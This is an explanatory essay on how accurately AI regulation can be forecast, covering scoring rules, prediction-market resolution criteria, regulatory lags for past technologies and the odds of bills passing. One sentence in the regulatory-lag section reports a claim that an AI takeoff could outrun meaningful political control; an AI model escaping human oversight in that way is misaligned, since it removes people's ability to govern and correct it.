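# How accurately the course of AI regulation can be forecast from past technology law

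## What would count as an accurate forecast of AI regulation?

AI regulation means the binding rules that governments make for developing, selling and using artificial intelligence, including statutes such as the European Union's AI Act, orders from presidents and agencies, and US state laws. Companies, campaigners and officials want to predict these rules, and many of them reason from precedents, such as that most bills fail, that new technologies often go years without rules of their own, and that governments copy one another. Others think AI moves too fast, or matters too much, for the history of cars, drugs or the internet to be much of a guide. The only way to settle this disagreement is to compare forecasts with outcomes, which requires forecasts precise enough to turn out wrong.

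### What a forecaster has to name

The forecast that governments will regulate AI is too vague to be proved wrong. It combines four predictions: whether a government will make a rule, when it will do so, what the rule will require, and whether the rule will still bind anyone some years later. A forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about another. Someone who predicted in early 2023 that Washington would impose duties on AI developers within the year would have been right, because that October President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. But any forecast that those duties would last failed in January 2025, when the Trump administration repealed the order on its first day in office, as Lawfare recounted.

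The four predictions need different kinds of answer. Predicting whether a rule will come requires a single probability and a deadline, because "yes, eventually" is safe but nearly useless. Predicting timing requires probabilities spread over a range of dates. Predicting content involves many smaller predictions, such as whether the law covers developers or only users of AI, whether it requires a licence or only disclosure, and whether it preempts state law, meaning that a federal rule displaces state rules on the same matter. Predicting durability requires its own time horizon, and the answer depends partly on the legal form. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, but the State of AI Report described a statute from Congress with an express preemption clause as the durable way to settle the matter.

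Laws also arrive in stages. Someone proposes a text, a legislature enacts it, its duties begin to apply, and a regulator enforces them by demanding information, opening investigations or imposing fines. The duties often begin to apply long after enactment and in instalments. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023) called the political agreement of 8–9 December 2023 a watershed, though the Act did not yet bind anyone. After the European Parliament's final vote in March 2024, another law firm, Slaughter and May, listed the remaining steps: linguistic checks, endorsement by the member states, publication in the EU's Official Journal, and entry into force 20 days after that. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, eight of the Act's bans took effect in February 2025 and a ninth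 does so in December 2026. So a forecast that the EU would "regulate AI by 2024" was right or wrong depending on which stage the forecaster meant.

Three questions on public forecasting sites show that a forecast's accuracy depends on which event it is scored against. Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023) concerned only the Parliament's opening position, and the answer, in June 2023, was yes. Schoenegger's *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (2021), also on Metaculus, concerned passage of the Act itself, and the answer was 21 May 2024. Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) depended on whether the text would appear in the Official Journal before 25 May 2024, and the answer was no. A prediction that the Act would be "done" by late May 2024 was therefore right on Metaculus and wrong on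 Good Judgment Open.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasters of law often start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. The choice of reference class usually affects the forecast more than the arithmetic does. A bill to license AI developers belongs to the class of all bills before Congress, to the class of technology bills, and perhaps to the classes of bills with sponsors from both parties or bills that followed a public scare. Each class can have a different base rate. People who trust base rates and people who think AI breaks the pattern often disagree about which past cases AI resembles, if any.

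A baseline is a simple rule that a forecast must beat, such as "no bill passes". That rule is hard to beat in legislatures where most bills fail, and explaining why requires a way to score forecasts.

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier put forward in 1950. It is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an event that happens counts as 1 and an event that does not counts as 0. In the notation of the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, with forecast f and outcome o for each of N events:

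Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Take ten bills, of which one passes, and four forecasters:

| Forecast | Squared gaps, nine failed bills | Squared gap, the bill that passed | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every bill | 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 0% for every bill | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 50% for every bill | 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10% |
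| 60% for the bill that passed, 5% for the others | 9 × 0.0025 = 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0.018 | 100% |

Accuracy here means the share of correct calls, counting a probability of 50% or more as a yes and anything lower as a no, as defined in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025). If one bill in ten passes, a forecaster who gives every bill a 10% chance and one who gives every bill 0% are both 90% accurate, though neither can tell which bills will pass. The Brier score, where lower is better, separates them slightly, at 0.09 and 0.10. It also rewards honesty, since a person who believes each bill has a 10% chance expects a better score by reporting 10% than by rounding down to zero. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule, and accuracy does not have the property because both reports count as a no.

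A harsher proper rule is the logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A forecaster who gave 0% to a bill that passed scores minus infinity. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a less extreme example: moving from 99% to 99.9% gains about 0.009 if the forecaster is right and loses about 2.3 if wrong. This penalty for overconfidence matters in AI regulation, where "Congress will do nothing" is so often the safe prediction.

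The score of 0.25 for saying 50% every time tempts people to treat anything lower as skill. Among bills that mostly die, it is no such thing. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always states the correct base rate b can expect a score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin tosses, 0.09 for events that happen one time in ten and 0.0475 for events that happen one time in twenty. A score of 0.09 on ten obscure bills may therefore show nothing beyond knowledge that bills fail, whereas 0.20 on evenly balanced court cases would be a real achievement. The remedy is to compare each score with its own baseline. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by the baseline's, so that 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfection. Against "no bill passes", the forecaster who says 10% throughout earns 0.10, and the forecaster who singled out the winning bill earns 0.82.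 (Brier's own version of the formula runs from 0 to 2, so scores on that scale are twice as large for the same yes-or-no forecasts.)

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so about 70% of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen. It is necessary but easy to fake. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. Someone who gives every cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about who is more likely to win. Someone who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest is less well calibrated but far more useful. The second forecast has only a slightly better Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

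One good year is also weak evidence of forecasting skill. If a forecaster's 70% predictions come true only 60% of the time, at least seven will still come true in about 38% of sets of ten independent predictions. AI regulation has so far produced few settled questions, and their outcomes are linked, since one election can decide a dozen of them. A forecaster who assumed a winner in the 2024 American election would have looked very good or very bad on most questions about federal policy in 2025, depending on whether that assumption was right.

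### Predicting what has already happened

A fair score also requires an out-of-sample test, which uses cases the forecaster or model could not have learned from. The cleanest way to get one is to wait for new events, but that takes months or years. Researchers therefore often backtest, which means having a forecaster make predictions as if from a past date and scoring them against what followed. The danger is leakage, in which the model already has information about the outcome it is asked to predict.

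Leakage is easiest to see with language models. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) observes that a model trained on commentary from 2021 and 2022 does not need to infer from a 2021 US Federal Reserve statement that inflation is about to rise, because its training text already reports the rise. Similarly, a model trained on text written after the EU passed its AI law could correctly "forecast" that outcome from 2021 without any skill at prediction. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes this leakage through a model's weights from leakage through its inputs, such as data that officials revised later. Cleaning the input data does not remove leakage through the weights.

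Search tools with a date limit also leak later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, the results leaned towards American politics, an association that dates from the Capitol riot of January 2021. Even the choice of questions can reveal answers. For example, a 2021 question was whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the question is being graded in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of one published set of test questions and 10% of another had flaws of this kind. People who study the history of regulation face a milder version of this problem, because a reference class built from famous laws leaves out technologies that were never regulated.

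### Where the probabilities come from

Live forecasts avoid most of these problems, and a handful of public sites supply most of those about AI law. Metaculus users submit probabilities without betting money, and the site publishes the median, giving more weight to recent forecasts. Good Judgment Open, run by the forecasting company Good Judgment, also combines its users' probabilities into a crowd forecast, and it ranks users by their Brier scores relative to one another. Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If a "yes" share trades at 65 cents, Polymarket treats that as a chance of about 65%. Buyers and sellers rarely quote the same price, so analysts usually use the midpoint. The reliability of that estimate depends partly on trading volume. The magazine Asterisk (2026) examined thousands of Kalshi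 and Polymarket contracts and found that heavier trading was associated with better accuracy in markets that lasted 90 days or more, but it found no significant link in shorter ones.

Forecasters can easily disagree about what "AI regulation" means, so each site publishes resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether the answer is yes or no. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract, and Polymarket warns traders that the rules, not the title, settle the outcome. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The broker Robinhood's listing for the contract *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* explained that the Act did not count, because it governs publication and not the creation, training or use of language models. A federal law like the EU's ninth ban,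 which is aimed at much the same harm but applies to the AI systems themselves, would have counted.

Resolution criteria also differ between sites. The short summary in Kalshi's *AI regulation becomes federal law this year?* covers any law "regulating AI", but the full terms, in Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION*, count only laws that forbid language-model products, limit their training, bar certain uses or restrict trade in them across borders. On a strict reading, a federal law that only required developers to publish safety plans would not count. It would have met the criteria of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes*, which include mandatory transparency standards. That question excluded executive orders, while Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* counts them.

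A forecasting question's definitions have to cover awkward cases. *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, a question on the play-money site Manifold, counts a law that penalises states for regulating AI, even if it does not forbid them to, but does not count implicit preemption. *When will a national law be in force in the US* counts every year after a law takes effect as a yes, even if the law is later repealed, so it measures when a law first takes effect but not whether it lasts.

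Two prediction-market prices on apparently the same event can differ without either being wrong. In early June 2026, ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* showed Kalshi's contract at 17%, and ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* showed Polymarket's at 9%. Differences in wording probably explain some of that gap, and some may be noise, since total trading in the Kalshi contract was only about $7,100.

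### The main AI rules so far

- 1 March 2022: China's rules on recommendation algorithms take effect.
- 10 January 2023: China's rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated images, sound, video and text, take effect.
- 15 August 2023: China's interim measures on generative AI services for the public take effect.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI.
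- 17 May 2024: Colorado's governor signs an act against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, which legislators later delay.
- 1 August 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force, with duties that phase in over several years.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs an order to remove barriers to American AI development.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, a transparency law for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.
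- 11 December 2025: Trump signs the order against state AI laws.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, which sets safety and incident-reporting duties for frontier AI developers.

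## How long after a new technology arrives does regulation follow?

Governments made most of the AI rules listed above between 2022 and 2025. Whether that was quick depends on how long they took to regulate earlier technologies. Regulatory lag is the time between a technology's arrival and the first binding rules made for it. If past lags were fairly regular, a forecaster could use them to predict when the next rule will come. But people can reasonably disagree about when a technology arrived and which binding rules came first, and lists of past cases tend to leave out technologies that never got rules.

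### Why rules tend to come late

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, is the best-known exponent of the "pacing problem", which he described in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) argues that technology accelerates, as in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, while legislatures can take up only a few issues each session, agencies must produce more and more analysis before issuing a rule, and courts follow old precedents. As a result, some problems go without rules, and others fall under rules that no longer fit. Marchant gives the US Clean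 Air Act as an example of outdated rules. In 1990 Congress set escalating duties for states whose air broke the ozone limit and tied those duties to the limit then in force, although the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to review the limit every five years. When the agency replaced the limit in 1997, the duties no longer made sense.

Marchant uses measurements of chip density to support the claim that technology advances quickly, but relies mainly on examples and the opinions of experts in fields such as nanotechnology for the claim that law is slow. The examples are real, but they do not give forecasters a numerical estimate of how long regulation takes to follow.

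Some delay is also deliberate. In *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for actuaries, Margan gives two reasons why regulators choose to wait. Early rules can stifle a technology, and many inventions fail, which would waste the effort of writing rules for them. But some companies grow as fast as they can while the law is unclear, so that their products have too many users to ban by the time regulators act.

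That last point is close to an older argument by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). One half of his dilemma appears in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". The other half is that by the time the harm is plain, change has become expensive and slow, because firms, habits and infrastructure have grown up around the technology. Faster legislation would ease Marchant's problem but do little for Collingridge's, since in his account people don't know enough at the start to foresee the harm. Nanotechnology shows how much can be unknown. Rejeski, in *Public Policy on the Technological Frontier*, cites an estimate that thorough safety testing of just 190 nanomaterials already in production would cost almost $1.2 billion and take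 34 to 53 years.

In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that people cite Collingridge's dilemma far more than they engage with his arguments. Collingridge did not think control was hopeless, and recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring reversible decisions.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares Collingridge's dilemma with what happened after he wrote about it. He drew mostly on nuclear power, pollution and the car, and industrial democracies have since controlled many of those risks rather well. Advocates of control usually lose at first, but rules catch up as the activity grows and evidence of harm and of workable remedies accumulates. This pattern supports predictions that rules will come eventually. But the article finds control harder where the causes of harm are new, where the risk depends on how people respond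 to the technology, or where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined capability. AI resembles these cases more than it resembles industrial pollution.

### Does existing law already fill the gap?

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that existing law usually governs a new technology before any special rule appears. Lag statistics count only the years until the special rule, so they can give the impression that nothing governed the technology in the meantime. General law already lets injured people sue, enforces contracts and punishes fraud, whatever tool the wrongdoer used, and courts adapt it case by case. In Dickinson's view, a special statute often adds little except rules that go out of date quickly and favour the companies that lobbied over them.

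Regulators and courts sometimes apply existing law to new technologies. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration sought a $10,000 fine from Raphael Pirker, who had flown a small drone over the University of Virginia, under an old rule against careless or reckless flying. The National Transportation Safety Board held in November 2014 that a drone counts as an aircraft, so the rule covered it. The agency issued its first registration rule for small drones a year later. In Britain, the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held in 2003 that a 1990 statute on embryos applied to embryos made by cloning, which Parliament had not had in mind. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes federal regulators in 2023 extending their existing powers to automated systems without waiting for Congress.

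Measured lags therefore overstate the gap, but by widely varying amounts. Before 1990, few American prosecutors brought cases against people who broke into telephone networks, partly because they lacked suitable laws and expertise. Experts also disagreed about whether existing law allowed self-driving cars. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that they were illegal in all 50 states, while Ryan Calo of Stanford argued that no specific law banned them. Google's cars had already covered more than 100,000 miles when the company announced the project in 2010. General law also tends to apply after somebody has been hurt, and it is least useful where a harm is spread thinly over many people or has no obvious defendant.

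Dickinson's argument is a better guide to what legislatures should do than to what they will do. Dickinson's own history describes a repeated pattern of wonder, then fear, then legislation, with examples including novels, comic books, film, radio and video games. Anyone who accepts that history should expect many AI statutes, including some that Dickinson would think unnecessary.

### What the record shows

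Few people have tried to measure the lag systematically. In *Regulatory lags for New Technology* (2013), the independent writer Gwern Branwen reported that most research concerned delays inside heavily regulated industries, such as how long insurers wait to change their prices, rather than the time from an invention to its first rules. He estimated that lag at about 30 years for computer hacking, more than six for self-driving cars and more than five for high-frequency trading. He concluded that governments respond on the scale of political cycles, and that an AI takeoff lasting half a decade or more could therefore happen without meaningful political control.

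Branwen's figures come from rough notes, and his 30-year figure for hacking is the weakest. He dates "blue boxes", devices for making free calls, to the mid-1960s and the main American computer-crime statute to the mid-1980s, a gap of about 20 years. Reaching 30 requires counting into the 1990s, when prosecutions were still sporadic and light. For self-driving cars, he counts from 2005, when several vehicles finished a desert race organised by the US military's research agency, to Nevada's law of 2011. Google had asked for that law, which directed officials to write rules for testing and left liability largely open.

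The table below covers ten technologies, with two rows each for aviation and social media. It gives the lag to the first binding rule aimed at the technology and to the first detailed national rules with somebody to enforce them. Local rules may have come earlier in a few rows, so the shorter lags are upper limits.

| Technology and place | Start | First binding rule | Lag (years) | Detailed national rules | Lag (years) |
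|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, US | 1807, Fulton's commercial service | 1838, federal inspections | 31 | 1871, federal inspection service | 64 |
| Cars, US | 1896, first batch of cars on sale | 1901, Connecticut speed limit | 5 | 1966, national safety act | 70 |
| Aviation, US | 1903, Wright brothers | 1911, Connecticut licensing law | 8 | 1926, Air Commerce Act | 23 |
| Aviation, UK | 1903, Wright brothers | 1911, power to close airspace | 8 | 1920, Air Navigation Act | 17 |
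| Radio, US | 1896, Marconi's patent application | 1910, radios compulsory on larger ships | 14 | 1927, Federal Radio Commission | 31 |
| Recombinant DNA, US | 1973, genes moved between organisms | 1976, conditions on federal research money | 3 | No federal statute | 53+ |
| IVF, UK | 1978, first birth | 1990, licensing act | 12 | Same act | 12 |
| Human cloning, UK | 1996, birth of Dolly the sheep | 2001, ban | 5 | Same act | 5 |
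| Hacking, US | About 1965, blue boxes | 1978, Florida statute | 13 | 1986, federal statute | 21 |
| Consumer drones, US | 2010, first popular model | 2015, registration rule | 5 | 2016, rules for commercial flights | 6 |
| Social media, EU | 2004, Facebook | 2018, rules on video platforms | 14 | 2022, Digital Services Act | 18 |
| Social media, UK | 2004, Facebook | 2020, rules on video platforms | 16 | 2023, Online Safety Act | 19 |

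The median lag to a first rule is 10 years, and the middle half of the cases falls between 5 and 14 years. The median lag to detailed national rules is 20 years, counting recombinant DNA as still having none.

The first rules came quickly where officials could treat a new technology as a version of something they already regulated, as with cars on public roads and drones in public airspace. Genetic engineering got its first rules fastest of all, but for a different reason. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) recounts that scientists themselves wrote these rules, with government observers present. The US National Institutes of Health then made similar containment rules a condition of its grants. Researchers seldom asked for rules in the other cases, so a forecaster who models AI on genetic engineering is assuming that AI developers will ask for them and that a funding agency will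 have the same power over those developers.

Apart from steamboats, first rules show no clear trend towards shorter lags, though detailed national rules have mostly come sooner for newer technologies. A reader who commented on Branwen's notes put aviation at 17 to 23 years and doubted that drones would take 20, since "the world spins faster now". Drones got their first rule in five years, but so did American cars more than a century earlier. The first EU rule for social media took 14 years, as long as the first American rule for radio. Sudden disasters shortened some of these lags, and steamboat explosions hurried Congress more than once.

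### Moving the start and the finish

Each row of the table depends on whether "arrival" means a technology's invention, its first commercial use or its use by large numbers of people, so the table is less reliable than it looks. Cars and steamboats show how much this choice matters.

| Arrival counted from | Lag to first rule (years) | Lag to detailed national rules (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Cars: Benz's patent, 1886 | 15 | 80 |
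| Cars: first American batch on sale, 1896 | 5 | 70 |
| Cars: Ford's mass-market Model T, 1908 | −7 | 58 |
| Steamboats: Fitch's demonstration, 1787 | 51 | 84 |
| Steamboats: Fulton's service, 1807 | 31 | 64 |
| Steamboats: common on American rivers, about 1830 | 8 | 41 |

Any lag from minus 7 to 80 years is defensible for the American car, and none of the six figures involves a factual error. Someone who thinks regulators are too slow will tend to measure from the invention to the 1966 act, while someone who thinks they rush in will tend to measure from the Model T to Connecticut's law. The end point can also be set later. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* credits the Chicago Convention of 1944 with unified rules for international air travel, which would put aviation's lag at 41 years.

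The length of the lag also depends on whether regulation includes soft law, the lawyers' term for guidelines and codes of conduct that nobody can enforce directly in court. Marchant and a colleague had catalogued 634 such programmes for AI by 2021, according to the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Counting them would make AI's lag look short. But about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring they delivered what they promised, which is a good reason to reserve "regulation" for binding rules.

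Britain's first rules for motor cars were written before the cars existed. Parliament passed the Locomotive Acts of 1861 and 1865 with heavy steam engines in mind. The 1865 act limited road locomotives to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required a person to walk ahead with a red flag. Karl Benz patented his car in 1886, so the lag from the technology to the 1865 act was minus 21 years. When motor cars reached Britain, they fell under these rules until Parliament exempted light vehicles in 1896, which was the important change for British motorists.

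AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* treats the red flag rules as a warning. It argues that they addressed fears about horses, delayed the gains from faster travel, and left the public unprepared for the higher speeds that came later. It applies the same argument to general-purpose AI, saying that rules written for older kinds of software will miss new harms and lose new benefits. The red flag rules support the claim that legislators sometimes act early and badly, but early rules can work. The 1990 embryo statute also predated the technique it later covered, and it held up well. For forecasting, a search for a technology's first rule therefore has to begin before the technology's own start date.

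### The technologies that drop out of the list

The ten technologies in the main table all have a first rule because lists of this kind leave out technologies that never got one, a flaw called survivorship bias. The lag of an unregulated technology is still partly known. An invention that has gone 20 years without a rule has a lag of at least 20 years, which statisticians call a censored value.

Suppose that governments regulated five technologies after 3, 5, 8, 12 and 14 years. The median lag is 8 years. If four others arrived 20 years ago and still have no rules, their lags are above 20 years, and the median of all nine is 14. With six unregulated technologies instead of four, the median would be above 20 years, but its exact value would not yet be known.

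The same facts can be used to estimate an annual hazard, the chance that an event which has not yet happened will happen in the next year. The estimate is the number of rules divided by the total years without them. The five regulated technologies went a combined 42 years without rules, so the hazard seems to be 5/42, or about 12% a year. Including the 80 years that the other four have gone without rules so far lowers it to 5/122, or about 4%. This calculation assumes that the chance is the same every year, which is rarely true, but it shows that ignoring the unregulated cases can make rules look about three times as likely as they are.

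Real cases move the figures in the same direction. The rows for IVF and human cloning describe Britain, where Parliament legislated. In the United States, Congress required IVF clinics to report their success rates in 1992 but never created a national licensing system. The House of Representatives passed bans on human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither. Replacing the two British rows with American ones, with lags of at least 48 years for IVF and 30 for cloning, raises the median wait for detailed national rules from 20 years to about 27.

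Whether a technology counts as regulated is a matter of judgement. Marchant wrote for the Carnegie Council in 2021 that the United States still had no nanotechnology-specific hard law, 15 years after he had joined discussions in which some people insisted on it. But in 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency had issued a rule requiring companies to report on the nanoscale chemicals they make. Marchant presumably did not count this rule because it required only one-time reporting and was hardly a safety regime. A forecaster who did count it would classify nanotechnology as regulated instead of censored.

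Counting only technologies that already have rules would also make newer ones seem to get rules sooner, even if nothing had changed. A technology that arrived in 2015 can be counted only if its rules followed within 11 years.

### AI on the same clocks

AI's arrival could plausibly be dated to at least three events. The field took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current wave of investment. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought AI to a mass audience.

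| Rule | From 1956 | From 2012 | From ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law on AI in job interviews, January 2020 | 64 years | 8 years | 35 months before |
| China's rules on recommendation algorithms, March 2022 | 66 years | 10 years | 9 months before |
| China's generative AI measures, August 2023 | 67 years | 11 years | 8 months after |
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | 67 years | 11 years | 11 months after |
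| EU AI Act in force, August 2024 | 68 years | 12 years | 20 months after |
| EU AI Act's first bans apply, February 2025 | 69 years | 13 years | 26 months after |
| California's SB 53 takes effect, January 2026 | 70 years | 14 years | 37 months after |
| Comprehensive US federal statute, none by December 2026 | 70+ years | 14+ years | 48+ months |

How quickly regulation followed AI depends on the starting date. Measured from 1956, AI went without rules of its own for longer than any technology in the main table. Measured from 2012, the lag to a first rule was 8 to 12 years, close to the median of 10. Measured from ChatGPT's release, regulation was extremely fast, and two of the rules came before the release. People can therefore cite the same statutes to argue that AI fits the historical pattern or that it breaks it.

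Some of these starting dates are better than others. ChatGPT's release is too late for the EU, because the European Commission had proposed the AI Act 19 months earlier. The adopted Act includes provisions on general-purpose models that the proposal lacked, so ChatGPT plausibly affected its content more than its timing. The 1956 date is too early, because for decades AI was mainly a research subject with few products that anyone would have wanted to regulate. *Accountability in AI* (2021) starts roughly when officials begin to discuss a subject seriously. It estimates that the EU moved from widespread discussion of principles to a formal proposal about twice as fast for AI as for data protection, and warns that the haste raises the risk of ineffective rules. Two cases cannot establish a trend, but for someone following a current policy debate, the start of serious official discussion is a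 more useful starting point than the date of an inventor's patent.

AI's lag is even shorter if we count laws that apply to AI without naming it. Since 1995, EU data-protection law has given people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions made by machines alone.

Counted from AI's three possible start dates of 1956, 2012 and 2022, the median lag of 10 years predicts the first AI rules in 1966, 2022 and 2032. The 2022 prediction is right for China, two years late for Illinois and two years early for the EU. But 2012 is easy to choose as the start date now that the rules are known. A forecaster in late 2022 who treated ChatGPT as the arrival of a new technology would have missed by almost a decade. Even from 2012, the forecast should have been a range from 2017 to 2026, because the middle half of first-rule lags runs from 5 to 14 years.

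The record is more useful for a question that is still open, such as when the United States will have a comprehensive federal AI statute. Counting from 2012, AI has gone 14 years without one, so the right comparison is with technologies that had also gone 14 years without detailed national rules. Nine rows of the main table qualify. Three of the nine got such rules within the next five years and five within the next ten, which implies a chance of about 8% a year. With only American cases, including IVF and cloning, eight qualify. None of them got detailed national rules within five years, and two did within ten, which implies a little under 3% a year. Eight or nine cases are too few to show which figure is more accurate, and the difference between them comes almost entirely from Britain and the EU.

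## How well can the fate of a single bill be predicted?

A comprehensive federal AI statute would have to begin as a bill, and most bills fail. A forecast that a given bill won't pass is nearly always right in the US Congress, less reliable in the states and usually wrong in the European Union.

### How many bills become law

Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not passed by the end dies with it. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*, a public tally, lists 113,248 measures for the eight Congresses from 2009 to January 2025, of which 2,539 (2.2%) became law. A forecaster who predicted that every measure would fail would have been right about 98% of the time but would have missed every law.

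A bill's odds of becoming law in Congress have fallen over time. POPVOX (2011) reported that Congress had passed about 5% of its bills since 1999, while LegiScan's figure for 2023–24 was 1.4%. Part of that drop is due to a difference in counting, because LegiScan includes resolutions, most of which cannot become law, and POPVOX left them out. Much of the rest is due to the number of measures introduced, which rose from about 11,000 in 2009–10 to more than 19,000 in 2023–24, while the number of laws stayed between 275 and 365 per Congress.

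Congress also enacts many of its laws late in its two-year term. PolitiFact found that the Congress of 2023–24 had enacted 42 of 11,877 bills by 26 March 2024, with 15 of its 24 months gone. The total had reached 137 when two weeks remained, according to the Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive in the modern era*. The final total was 275, so about half of that Congress's laws came after that point. A bill therefore has much worse odds in a forecasting question that closes in November than in one that closes in early January. The 101 measures that the current Congress had enacted by mid-June 2026 are also a poor guide to its final total.

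Federal enactment rates also depend on what a source counts as a law. Quorum, which sells legislative tracking software, reports in its *2025 State Legislative Trends Report* (2025) that Congress had enacted 28 of 6,638 bills, or 0.4%, by the middle of 2025. *2025 State Sessions Recap* (Stowe and Xu, 2025) gives a rate of 2.3% for 2025. The higher figure probably includes resolutions. In the first 100 days of that Congress, Quorum counted 133 enacted measures, of which 131 were resolutions and two were bills.

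States pass a far larger share of their bills. Quorum's report counts 15,951 laws from 130,120 state bills by mid-2025, or 12%. van Erven (2026), *2026 State Session Recap Report*, gives figures for every state as of 17 August 2026, which work out to about 16% overall and 19.5% for the median state. Stowe and Xu report an average of 28% for 2025. Averaging the states' rates raises the figure because it gives small, efficient legislatures as much weight as New York, and resolutions probably raise it further. Stowe and Xu report more than 3,200 enacted bills for Texas in 2025, while van Erven reports 1,206 for the same session, although both reports come from FiscalNote.

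Enactment rates differ much more between states than between trackers. In van Erven's figures, Colorado enacted 70% of its bills and Minnesota 1.1%. Arkansas enacted 97%, but in a short session devoted almost entirely to budget bills that had to pass. A forecast for a state AI bill should therefore start with the state it is in.

Even a state's own passage rate can overstate a controversial bill's chances. Alex Valdez, a Colorado state representative, told Stowe and Xu that around 60% of the state's bills are clean-ups, revisions and updates that few people oppose, and that the hundred or so bills on big policy questions are more likely to fail. Most serious AI bills fall in the second group. A bill's odds also improve at each stage it survives. Over 33 years, according to the California Globe, 45% of California's bills reached the governor, who vetoed 17.6% of those. A bill therefore had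 a 37% chance of becoming law when introduced and an 82% chance once it reached the governor. SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of frontier AI, reached the governor, who vetoed it.

### Picking out the exceptions

To beat the base rate, a forecaster must use early information to identify the two or three bills in a hundred that will pass. Nay (2016), in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, tried this with 68,863 bills from the 107th to the 113th Congress (2001 to 2015), of which 2,513 became law. He trained his model only on earlier Congresses, as a real forecaster would have to, and tested it out of sample by predicting every bill in the next one. He repeated the exercise seven times.

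The model has two sources of information. One is the text. For each chamber, Nay trained one language model on bills that had passed and another on bills that had failed, and then calculated how probable each sentence of a new bill was under each. Bayes' rule turns the two probabilities into a forecast:

P(law | sentence) = bE / (bE + (1 − b)F)

Here b is the share of that chamber's past bills that became law, E is the sentence's probability under the model of enacted bills, and F is its probability under the model of failed bills. If b is 4% and a sentence is ten times as likely under the enacted model as under the failed one, the formula gives 29%. The bill's score is the average over all its sentences. The other source is context: the sponsor's party and its share of the chamber, how many terms the sponsor has served, committee seats, the number of cosponsors, the subject, the bill's length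 and the month. Three statistical methods each produced a forecast from these inputs, and a fourth learned how much weight to give each forecast.

Nay's baseline was the chamber's past enactment rate. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better, and the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen successful bill above a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

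| Information used | Brier, at introduction | AUC, at introduction | Brier, latest version | AUC, latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber's past rate (baseline) | 0.035 | 0.58 | 0.035 | 0.58 |
| Text only | 0.035 | 0.76 | 0.027 | 0.93 |
| Context only | 0.031 | 0.83 | 0.028 | 0.87 |
| Text and context | 0.029 | 0.85 | 0.021 | 0.96 |

When a bill is introduced, its sponsor and committee predict its fate better than its text does. A model that uses only the text ranks bills better than chance, but its probabilities are no more accurate than the baseline's. Adding the text to contextual information such as the sponsor and committee improves the Brier score only from 0.031 to 0.029. The full model's Brier skill score, which measures its improvement on the baseline, is 0.17 at introduction and 0.40 with the latest version of each bill.

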